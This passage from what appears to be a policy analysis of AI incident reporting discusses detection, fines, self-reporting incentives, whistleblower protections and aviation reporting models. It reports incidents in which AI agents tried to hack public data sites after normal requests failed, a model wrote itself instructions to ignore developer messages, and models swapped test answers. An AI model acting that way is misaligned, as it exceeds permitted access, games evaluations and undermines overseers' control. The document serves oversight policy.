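Much of the outside detection came from Transluce, a nonprofit research group that studies the behaviour of AI systems. Its researchers did not need access to any developer's logs. Their paper *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a public security service that scans web addresses on request. Agents had been sending their own requests through the service, and many of the records were public.

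Cable and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. In May and June 2026, agents tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents appear to have been doing ordinary research tasks, and turned to hacking when normal requests failed. The researchers found no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but could not rule it out because the scanning service also allows private scans.

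The researchers traced the activity back to 6 March, about two months before the earliest previously reported activity by a swarm of agents. One early request was for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. They also found bursts of requests for theme park figures and Thai government data from November 2025, but they are less confident that these came from the same agents. The most recent activity was on 16 September, a week before they published, so the behaviour may have continued after OpenAI began its review.

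A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages for its users. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The researchers told the department on 25 September, and a spokesperson said it had seen no impact on its services. The department had little reason to search its logs because there was no disruption to investigate.

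None of these records identifies a developer, so Cable and colleagues had to infer one. They linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI because the targets, tactics and timing matched those of the agents on the German wiki. Much of the traffic through the scanning service also collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it depends on OpenAI's admission that the wiki agents were its own. Otherwise, the researchers could have shown that the same agents were probably responsible for the attempts and the wiki activity, but not whose agents they were.

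In the Education Department records, more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those sought the data needed to answer one question in a public test of web research skills. The tag more directly suggests OpenAI, but anyone can write such a tag or run a public test. Canada's national archive received a similar set of 899 requests, 13 of which carried attacks. The researchers did not confidently attribute this set, although the tactics resembled those they had already linked to OpenAI.

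By October, attribution was failing more often. Two of the volunteer reports listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* are marked "Model and operator unknown". Another names the models involved, which include Grok 4.5 and two Chinese model families, but many people can run the same model, so the name may not identify the operator. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, and the developer may never see what happens. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy models.

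Public records also cover only agents that used services with public logs. Developers now know that researchers read these logs, so they may keep test agents off the internet, which would prevent incidents, or send the agents' traffic through private services, which would only hide incidents.

### Incidents that only employees can see

About half of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September left no evidence outside the company. In one, a model wrote instructions to itself in 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. In another, models exchanged answers through an internal software repository. There was no victim to complain and no archived copy to find. Incidents during internal use may often leave no outside evidence, although they can be among the most informative about a model that the public has not yet seen. If the developer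 doesn't report such an incident, the chance that it comes to light depends almost entirely on the developer's employees.

OpenAI announced a process for such cases along with the six incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation, Fried and Sabin report. Complicated cases, usually involving third parties, take longer. Employees whose request for disclosure is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The process probably helps with incidents that nobody had thought to escalate. But the company adopted it voluntarily and still makes the final decision, so the process is less helpful to an employee who thinks senior leadership is the problem.

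Such an employee needs someone outside the company to tell, and protection against dismissal for doing so. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees, but the law offers no reward for reporting.

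SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic might not qualify. Contractors also seem to be excluded, although an outside company had built the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents took place. The law doesn't list journalists among those an employee may tell. A general California statute protects all employees who report suspected violations of law, but SB 53 didn't require developers to report most of the incidents of 2026. To be protected, an employee who revealed one would have to show a danger on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or argue that the incident broke some other law, such as a computer intrusion law.

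European law is broader. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees and protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would give federal protection to people who report AI security flaws and dangers.

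When many people know about an incident, it can come to light even if each of them is unlikely to report it. If fifty employees know and each has a 1 percent chance of telling an authority, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. This assumes they decide independently, which is optimistic, because colleagues hear the same legal advice and see what happens to the first person who speaks. A developer could also reduce the chance to about 5 percent by telling only five people. Stronger protection for employees who report incidents might therefore lead a secretive company to restrict information internally, which would make its incidents harder to fix.

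### Counting what nobody reported

Public databases can't measure concealment directly, because they contain only incidents that somebody reported. Their entries often follow a company's announcement. For example, the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated a month after Anthropic disclosed the events. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) study 18 of the year's incidents but decline to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because they could examine only cases that had been disclosed.

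Company filings are another place to look. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and the models' labels closely matched a human coder's on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk before the incident and whether they did afterward.

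| | Risk type in the filings before the incident | Risk type not in the filings before |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Risk type not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents thus involved a type of risk that the company's filings didn't mention before or after the incident. Every one of the 950 was already in a public database, so none of them was hidden. Securities rules also don't require companies to disclose what is too small to matter to investors, and one misleading image in Google's search results is probably too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Allmendinger and colleagues treat the gaps as an absence of disclosure, not as violations of the law.

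The gaps support this reading. Filings missed 33 percent of the incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but 98 percent of those that harmed society at large, for example through disinformation. Failures can cost the company money, whereas harm spread across the public seldom gives anyone a claim against the company.

The 845 aren't candid reports either, because a company could be counted in that group by warning in general terms that its AI might make errors, then repeating the warning after the AI had made one. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent, which is in line with what Chincholikar and Chawla found. This sample, like theirs, leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet.

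A method ecologists use to count animals might also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose developers disclose 40 incidents and outside researchers independently find 20, of which 10 are on both lists. The researchers have found a quarter of the disclosed incidents. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there were 80. The two lists together contain 50, so 30 would be on neither list.

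The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In 2026, however, researchers often searched the sites and weeks that earlier reports had pointed to, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Incidents that leave no outside trace can't appear on the researchers' list, so the result would be a minimum at best.

A developer can apply similar reasoning to its own records. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search with a 50 percent chance of catching each incident would find all four only one time in sixteen. The result is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like and all of them came from tests built by the same partner. An unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder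 to spot.

### What better detection is worth

In the invented example from the first section, reporting an incident cost the developer $18 million net, and the incident cost $20 million if outsiders discovered it. With p, the probability of discovery, at 0.1, the penalty for concealment had to be at least $160 million. Raising p to 0.5 lowers the required penalty to $16 million ($18 million ÷ 0.5 − $20 million).

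The first increases in p reduce the required penalty the most. Moving p from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts it to $70 million. At 0.9, no penalty would be needed, since the risk of exposure alone would make hiding as costly as reporting. But even 0.5 is hard to reach, because outsiders have to see a trace, recognise it and name the developer. If they had an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of these three steps, p would be 0.51.

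A developer acts on its own estimate of p, so that estimate is the one that matters. Transluce's reports may have raised it for agents that operate on the public internet. They give a developer no reason to raise it for an incident that stays on its own servers. If p is still 0.1 for those incidents, the penalty still has to be $160 million.

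## Fines, audits and lower penalties for self-reporting

Even when outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident, a regulator can change the penalties for hiding it and for reporting it. Economists have studied how to set these penalties since the early 1990s, often for polluters. Their main result is that a regulator can reduce the penalty for people who confess without lowering the average penalty for the offence.

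### The price of a confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who can gain by doing something harmful. A regulator inspects each of them with probability p and fines any offender it finds an amount s, so an offender pays ps on average. The regulator can also offer a smaller fine, r, to anyone who confesses. An offender does at least as well by confessing whenever r ≤ ps, so if the regulator sets r at or slightly below ps, every offender confesses. Offenders still pay about ps on average, so the same people offend, but the regulator no longer has to inspect those who have confessed.

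In an invented example, 30 of 100 companies break a rule. The regulator inspects one company in ten, at $200,000 per inspection, and fines offenders $50 million. On average it spends $2 million and catches three of the 30, so each offender's expected fine is $5 million. If the regulator then offers to settle with anyone who confesses for $5 million, all 30 come forward. Inspecting a tenth of the other 70 companies costs $1.4 million, 30 percent less than before. The regulator collects an average of $150 million either way, but with the settlement offer it learns of all 30 violations instead of three.

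Those seven remaining inspections find nothing, because every offender has already confessed. The regulator still has to carry them out, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to confess. Kaplow and Shavell point out that, as a result, if inspectors sometimes make mistakes, the only people they punish for hiding an offence are innocent.

For AI, the extra information from self-reporting matters more than the savings on inspections. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, few enough for a state to inspect them all. Handling reports also costs money. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, with p at 0.1, confessions save money only if processing one costs less than a ninth as much as an inspection. They conclude that it may be better not to ask for reports of minor harms.

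A single price for confessing also assumes that every offender faces the same p. According to Kaplow and Shavell, one reason people stay silent in practice is that some know their own case is hard to detect. Suppose half of a developer's incidents leave traces on public websites and have a 30 percent chance of discovery, while the other half stay on its own servers and have a 2 percent chance. With a $50 million fine and an average p of 16 percent, the regulator would set the price of a confession at $8 million. The developer would report the public incidents, which carry an expected fine of $15 million each, and hide the internal ones, which carry an expected fine of $1 million. The regulator would mostly learn of incidents that outsiders were already likely to find, and would charge too little for them.

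### Checking reports at random

Audits can raise the chance of discovering an internal incident, but somebody has to decide which reports to check. The economist Robert Townsend studied this kind of problem in 1979 as "costly state verification". A lender can't see how well a borrower's business has done without paying for an audit. If the lender never audits, the borrower will always claim it can't pay, but auditing every time would be expensive. In Townsend's solution, the lender audits only when the borrower says it can't pay the agreed sum in full, because that is when the borrower could gain from lying.

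Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar rule for violations of differing severity, but with random checks. The regulator imposes the largest possible penalty for a false report and nothing extra for a true one. It checks a report with probability

(R − r) / (S − r)

where r is the charge for the violation reported, R is the charge for the worst violation and S is the maximum penalty. Let R be $10 million and S be $100 million. The regulator then checks 10 percent of companies that report nothing, 6.25 percent of those that report a minor violation with a $4 million charge, and none of those that confess to the worst. A company that passes off the worst violation as a minor one pays $4 million now and faces a 6.25 percent chance of paying another $96 million. That comes to $10 million on average, so it gains nothing by lying.

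A regulator following this rule would most closely scrutinize developers that report no incidents in a quarter, and would still check some of those that report only small ones. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) has a related result in a model of reporting over two periods. In that model, the cheapest testing policy that induces full disclosure makes later tests depend on whether the earlier news was good or bad for the party reporting it.

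With so few developers, sampling logs would make more sense than sampling companies. An auditor could pick random weeks of a developer's agent activity and search them for unauthorised actions. But if auditors examine a tenth of the logs and recognise half of the incidents in them, the audit has only a 5 percent chance of finding any given incident.

### What a $1 million fine can do

Kaplow and Shavell's regulator imposes the largest fine that an offender can pay. California's legislature stopped far short of that, at $1 million per violation. In the running example, a developer loses $18 million net by reporting an incident. If it hides the incident with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, it expects to lose

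0.1 × ($20 million + $1 million) = $2.1 million

Hiding the incident therefore saves the developer $15.9 million. The fine accounts for only $100,000 of the expected cost of hiding. Reporting would be cheaper only if p rose above 86 percent, or above 78 percent at the $3 million maximum that New York and Illinois set for repeat violations. A court might count several violations in one hidden incident, but with p at 0.1 it would have to count 160 before hiding cost as much as reporting. Some developers will obey the law anyway because their executives don't want to break it, but a fine of this size adds little to that motive.

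The European maximum, three percent of worldwide turnover, is a stronger deterrent. It reaches $160 million for a company with a turnover of about $5.3 billion, so in this example the EU could deter the largest developers if it were willing to impose the full fine. For a developer with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum would be $30 million, well short of the amount needed.

Lower fines for self-reporting don't fix the American laws. With a $1 million maximum fine and a 0.1 probability of detection, the right fine for a developer that self-reports is $100,000. California could waive even that without much effect, because the developer's losses from reporting come mainly from lawsuits, the investigation and departing customers. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator sets everything an offender pays, but a state AI regulator controls only a small part of it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose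 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), India's guidelines call for a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty, and no other jurisdiction in the survey treats the absence of a penalty as a deliberate design choice. By itself, that promise removes only the government's penalty, not the developer's other losses from reporting.

### The incentive not to look

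A heavy fine for concealment can make ignorance the cheapest option, because under the state laws a developer that never finds an incident has nothing to conceal. If the fine in the example rose to $160 million, reporting and hiding would each cost $18 million on average. Never finding out would cost $2 million, which is a one-in-ten chance of the $20 million loss with no penalty added.

Something similar happened under environmental rules in the United States when the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to explain why companies investigate themselves too little. An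 internal investigation produces documents and witnesses, which make the regulator more likely to learn of any problem the company leaves unfixed.

Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm. The regulator has a 30 percent chance of learning about it if the company has investigated, but only 15 percent if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $33.3 million so that a company that knows about the leak expects to pay $10 million, the full amount of the harm. A company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $5 million. If the leak would cost $7 million to fix, society gains $3 million from the repair. But even if investigating is free, the company would spend $2 million more by finding and fixing the leak than it expects to lose by staying ignorant. If the leak turns out to be too expensive to fix, investigating has doubled the company's expected fine.

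Companies can also investigate in ways that leave less evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes signs of this in cyber insurance, where insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an attack and suppress the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

A duty to disclose can discourage testing even without a fine. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) consider companies that can choose whether to study their products. Once a company has information about risks, consumers are better off if it must share it. But companies gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. Silence loses them only some sales, because consumers can't tell whether a silent company found something bad or never looked. Herresthal finds that when a regulator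 must decide whether to withdraw a product, the company may run fewer tests if the results are public, leaving the regulator with weaker evidence.

Mandatory disclosure doesn't always have this effect. In *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) study companies that can investigate a supplier's social and environmental record. Private investigation with voluntary disclosure produces the most information when the company doesn't know what it will find, but visible investigation with mandatory disclosure works better when it already knows the supplier's record. That seems reasonable, since others can infer that the record is bad if a company that knows it visibly declines to investigate. A developer probably resembles the informed company for a type of misbehaviour it has seen before, and the uninformed one for a new type.

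The same effect makes reporting laws hard to evaluate. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) makes this point, citing a 2026 article by the economists Friehe and Schulte on how disclosure rules affect companies' decisions to test. If a new mandate changes which tests developers run, a change in the number of dangerous findings may be due to the testing as much as to the models. A fall in reports, for example, could mean that models have become safer or that developers have stopped looking for dangers.

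Developers won't stop testing altogether, because they need to know what their models can do in order to sell them. They could more easily cut back on searching old logs for misbehaviour, which is expensive and brings in no revenue. If Anthropic had skipped its search of old test runs in July 2026, it would have had no break-ins to disclose.

### Making ignorance expensive

Pfaff and Sanchirico's remedy is a larger fine for companies that haven't investigated. In the leak example, the regulator would fine a company $33.3 million if it had investigated and $66.7 million if it hadn't. The company would expect to pay $10 million in either case, so investigating would no longer raise its expected fine.

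The difficulty is that regulators usually can't see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest indirect signs. One is how the violation came to light. If investigations tend to leave revealing documents, the regulator can impose a lower fine when it finds such a document and a higher one when it doesn't. In their example, it would charge eight times the harm without a document and one and a third times the harm with one. (The article prints "one-third", but the sums work only with one and a third.)

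This would be a strange rule for incident reporting. A document showing that a developer knew about an incident also shows that it failed to report one, so the discount would go to companies that documented the incidents they hid. Pfaff and Sanchirico's alternative, which bases the fine on disclosure, fits better. The regulator fines a company $10 million for a leak the company discloses and $66.7 million for one the regulator finds. A company that looks and discloses pays $10 million, the same as the expected fine for one that never looks, while a company that looks and hides the result expects to pay $20 million. However, Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose its smaller problems in the hope of keeping inspectors away from the large ones.

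They also propose an extra fine for harm caused by any problem that the company would have fixed had it known. This fine would suit a case where an internet connection was left open by mistake during a hacking test. Closing the connection takes almost no effort, so a developer that leaves it open for months probably hasn't checked.

These fines still depend on somebody discovering the harm. If not looking cuts the chance of discovery in the running example from 0.1 to 0.05, the penalty for not looking has to be $340 million before ignorance costs as much as reporting. Duties that an inspector can check directly are easier to enforce, such as keeping logs of what agents do, searching those logs and running specified tests. Suppose a monitoring programme costs $5 million a year and an inspector has a 90 percent chance of noticing its absence. A penalty of about $5.6 million would then make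 skipping the programme cost as much as running it. That exceeds California's maximum but is far more plausible than a $340 million fine.

Another advantage of logs is that they can be searched again later. Ding proposes that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential, mandatory records of developers' evaluations, so that it could compare what developers found with what they chose to publish. Financial regulators already impose a broadly similar duty. Some of their rules require companies to aggregate incidents and look for common root causes, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes.

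A minimum duty to look for failures works best when the failures are familiar, such as agents leaving their test environment, because legislators can't specify a search for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen. A developer can also put little effort into a required test, which is one argument for having outsiders assess models.

### What companies confessed to the EPA

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered polluters much the same bargain since 1995. Its fines have one part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law and another that punishes it according to the gravity of the offence. Under the agency's Audit Policy, a company escapes the whole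 punitive part if it meets these conditions:

- It finds the violation through a systematic audit programme.
- It discloses the violation within 21 days (originally ten), before the government or a plaintiff prompts it.
- It corrects the problem within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperates throughout.
- The violation isn't part of a repeated pattern and neither caused nor threatened serious harm.

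A company that finds the violation in some other way but meets the remaining conditions gets a 75 percent reduction.

The EPA called the policy a success, citing about 670 organisations that had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 self-disclosed cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with roughly 16,700 violations from the agency's ordinary enforcement over the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the self-disclosed violations but 17 percent of the others. In one group of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

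Three large cases supplied 1,493 of the self-disclosed violations, so they strongly affect these figures. A paperwork violation can also be serious if, for example, it leaves firefighters not knowing what a building contains. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore compared the fines that the EPA proposed before any discount, and these also suggested that the self-disclosed violations were less severe.

The pattern is what the reporting condition would predict. A company that admits to a missing form loses little beyond the fine, which the EPA was willing to cut, but one that admits to polluting a river may also be sued by its neighbours, which the EPA could not prevent. The study doesn't prove that companies were hiding their emissions, though, because the policy excluded violations that threatened serious harm and government inspectors may have concentrated on emissions.

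The companies that volunteered improved their compliance afterwards, though careful companies may also be the most likely to volunteer. Guerrero and Innes's study of American industries from 1989 to 2003 suggests that the reward for reporting should be limited. State laws that gave limited immunity to companies that audited and reported themselves tended to reduce toxic pollution, while laws that gave sweeping immunity increased it. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which breaking the rule becomes cheaper once the penalty for confessing falls below the expected fine.

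A similar discount for AI developers would probably bring in mostly minor incidents. These reports would be more useful than they were for the EPA, because governments currently learn so little about near misses. But a large number of reports would not be evidence that developers are also disclosing their worst incidents.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities offer a larger discount to members of cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. In the United States and the European Union, the first member to confess can avoid all government penalties, while the others can still be penalized.

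Suppose two companies in a cartel each expect another $30 million in profit if both stay silent, along with a 10 percent chance of a $100 million fine. Each then expects to gain $20 million if both stay silent. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays $100 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose $50 million. Once either company thinks there is more than about a 29 percent chance that its partner will confess, it does better to confess as well. The authority can therefore break up the cartel without finding new evidence, by giving each company reason to worry that the other will confess.

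A developer that hides its own incident usually has no partner that might report it, and offering leniency does not raise p if only one company knows. Leniency could work where a second company knows, such as the contractor that built Anthropic's hacking tests or a cloud provider that hosts such tests. If the law required both companies to report and only the first to do so escaped a penalty, neither could safely rely on the other's silence.

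Even a developer acting alone can have a reason to confess before investigators find evidence. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small when they have a lot. With a $160 million penalty and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the fine for confessing should be $16 million. If outside researchers find traces that raise the chance to 60 percent, the fine should rise to $96 million. If it stayed at $16 million, the developer would do better to wait, since it could confess for the same amount after the researchers found the traces, and might never have to pay at all.

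### Deposits

Fines can be hard to impose or collect. A start-up may not have $160 million, and a voluntary group of developers has no power to fine anyone. With the bond, or refundable deposit, that Kolt and colleagues propose, the group would already hold the money, so it wouldn't need a court to collect from a member that cheats.

Returning the deposit in instalments needs careful timing, because the developer can lose only what the group still holds. In the running example, a deposit of $160 million is just enough to make reporting pay when p is 0.1. Once the group has returned half, p must be at least 0.18, and when only $20 million is left, at least 0.45. The group could instead keep the full deposit until some time after a member leaves. The delay would have to be long, because many of the incidents of 2026 came to light only months after they happened. Tying up $160 million would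 also cost a developer about $8 million a year at 5 percent interest, unless the group invested the money and passed on the return.

Members would also have to agree on who decides whether a company has acted in good faith. Rivals have an interest in the answer, and a developer accused of hiding an incident may honestly have missed it. Kolt and colleagues suggest independent auditors for detecting misreporting under a regulatory scheme, and a voluntary group could use them too. The group could also return part of each deposit for things that are easier to verify, such as complete logs and finished searches. A member would then get that money back whether or not its searches found anything. That part of the deposit could be much smaller, because an auditor would nearly always notice if the work hadn't been done.

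## Confidentiality and immunity for those who report

Legislators can reduce what a developer loses by reporting instead of raising the penalty for hiding an incident. In the running example, a developer that reports an incident loses $20 million and gains $2 million, and the penalty for hiding it has to be at least $160 million. If the law cuts the loss from reporting to $5 million, the required penalty falls to $10 million (($5 million − $2 million) ÷ 0.1 − $20 million). If the law cuts the loss to $4 million, reporting costs no more than hiding even without a penalty.

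Four kinds of protection can reduce what a developer loses by reporting. Confidentiality limits who may read a report. Removing identifying details lets more people read it without learning whom it concerns. A limit on use stops regulators or courts from treating the report as evidence against whoever filed it. A reduced penalty for the developer still lets regulators and courts use the report as evidence.

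Each protection removes a different loss. Suppose the $20 million consists of $8 million in lawsuits, $5 million in lost customers, $4 million for the investigation, $2 million in competitive advantage lost to rivals and a $1 million fine.

| Protection | Loss it removes | Loss that remains | Penalty for hiding still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $20 million | $160 million |
| Fine waived | Fine | $19 million | $150 million |
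| Identifying details removed | Customers | $15 million | $110 million |
| Confidentiality | Customers and rivals | $13 million | $90 million |
| Limit on use as evidence | Lawsuits | $12 million | $80 million |
| Confidentiality and limit on use | Customers, rivals and lawsuits | $5 million | $10 million |
| Confidentiality, limit on use and fine waived | Everything except the investigation | $4 million | None |

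Removing the developer's name from a report doesn't stop rivals from learning from the technical details. The American state laws exempt reports from public records requests, but that doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit.

These figures overstate the benefit of protection. An outsider may still discover the incident after the developer reports it, and then the customers leave anyway. A developer that reports in confidence also earns less public credit for candour, and that credit is part of the $2 million benefit.

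### How American pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to a NASA newsletter (NASA, 2026).

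The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that punishes them. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to collect reports that reflect badly on its own work, which is another reason to have someone else run the system.

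A report goes through these steps, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a form. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the form within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA passes it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
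3. If the form describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can correct it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, without keeping a copy.
5. Analysts remove the remaining identifying details, combine reports of the same event and enter selected ones in a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

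The reporter then holds the only proof of who filed the report. The FAA has agreed not to ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation forbids the FAA from using them in enforcement, except reports about crimes and accidents. In 2021, the FAA wrote that nobody had breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, and it can then put a finding on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot produces the stamped strip and meets these conditions:

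- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the same person in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

For the pilot, this is free insurance. If the FAA has a 10 percent chance of noticing a violation and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in pay, filing the form saves the pilot $2,000 on average, and it doesn't make the FAA more likely to notice. One private pilot quoted in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) strayed into controlled airspace at Monterey, California, for about a minute and heard nothing from air traffic control. The report also describes a stretch of coast where radio contact has been poor for years, which other pilots would want to know about.

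Filing a report doesn't always protect a pilot from sanction. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, from a law firm, describes a case in which a pilot filed a report but lost the waiver because the NTSB held that the conduct wasn't inadvertent, even though it agreed that the pilot hadn't acted deliberately.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and by April the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA issued 35 alerts that June. NASA can't order anyone to act on the alerts, but some recipients do. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews might miss in bad weather.

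### What voluntary reports cannot show

NASA doesn't verify the reports, and the people who choose to file them aren't a random sample of those who fly, so the number of reports doesn't reliably show how common a hazard is. Intake fell 39 percent, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't mean that flying became 39 percent safer. If reports of a hazard double from 100 to 200, the hazard may have become twice as common, or it may be as common as before, with 20 percent of crews reporting it instead of 10 percent.

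The waiver probably also skews which problems get reported. Someone who has broken a rule gains more from filing than someone who has noticed a badly lit taxiway, so the reports may overstate how much of the danger comes from individual mistakes.

A single credible report can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. A report of the United crew's near miss would have been enough to warn TWA. A similar reporting system for AI could teach developers how agents get out of test environments, but a regulator would need something like random checks of the logs to learn how often this happens.

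### A European duty to report without blame

American pilots can choose whether to report, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They have 72 hours to tell their employer, which normally has another 72 to tell the authorities. Employers must also offer a channel for voluntary reports of anything else.

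The regulation combines this duty with what it calls a "just culture". Front-line staff don't face punishment for actions or mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. If the authorities know about an inadvertent violation only because someone reported it, they must not start proceedings over it, although national criminal law can override this. Employers must not penalise staff for what they report. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or when someone has plainly disregarded an obvious risk and fallen far short of professional standards.

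A person who was required to report an event and deliberately didn't can also lose protection if a colleague's report mentions them. This gives each of an airliner's two pilots a reason to report in case the other does.

The European Union also requires employers to act on what they learn from reports. If an employer analyses a report and finds a safety risk, it must send the authorities any preliminary findings and planned remedies within 30 days of the report. It must normally send the final results within three months. The employer must then carry out the remedies and check whether they work.

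The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) found that the number of reports per year had risen from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. But eleven countries had failed to name a body to enforce the protections. In small companies, colleagues could still work out from the circumstances who had reported an event. Some countries complained that collecting reports left little time to analyse them. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the Commission could not separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety measures.

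The American waiver and the European protections were written mainly for individuals, so neither transfers easily to AI. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, so the American waiver is useless to them. They fear their employer, so the European ban on retaliation would be more useful. AI companies themselves worry about lawsuits and customers. The European regulation leaves injured third parties free to sue, although countries may extend its protections to civil cases. The FAA's separate *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) lets companies disclose their own apparent violations.

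### Learning and accountability in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish systems meant for learning, which help others avoid a failure, from systems meant for accountability, which hold someone responsible for it. A single system rarely does both because the two aims call for opposite designs, and companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and a public complaints channel that can lead to audits.

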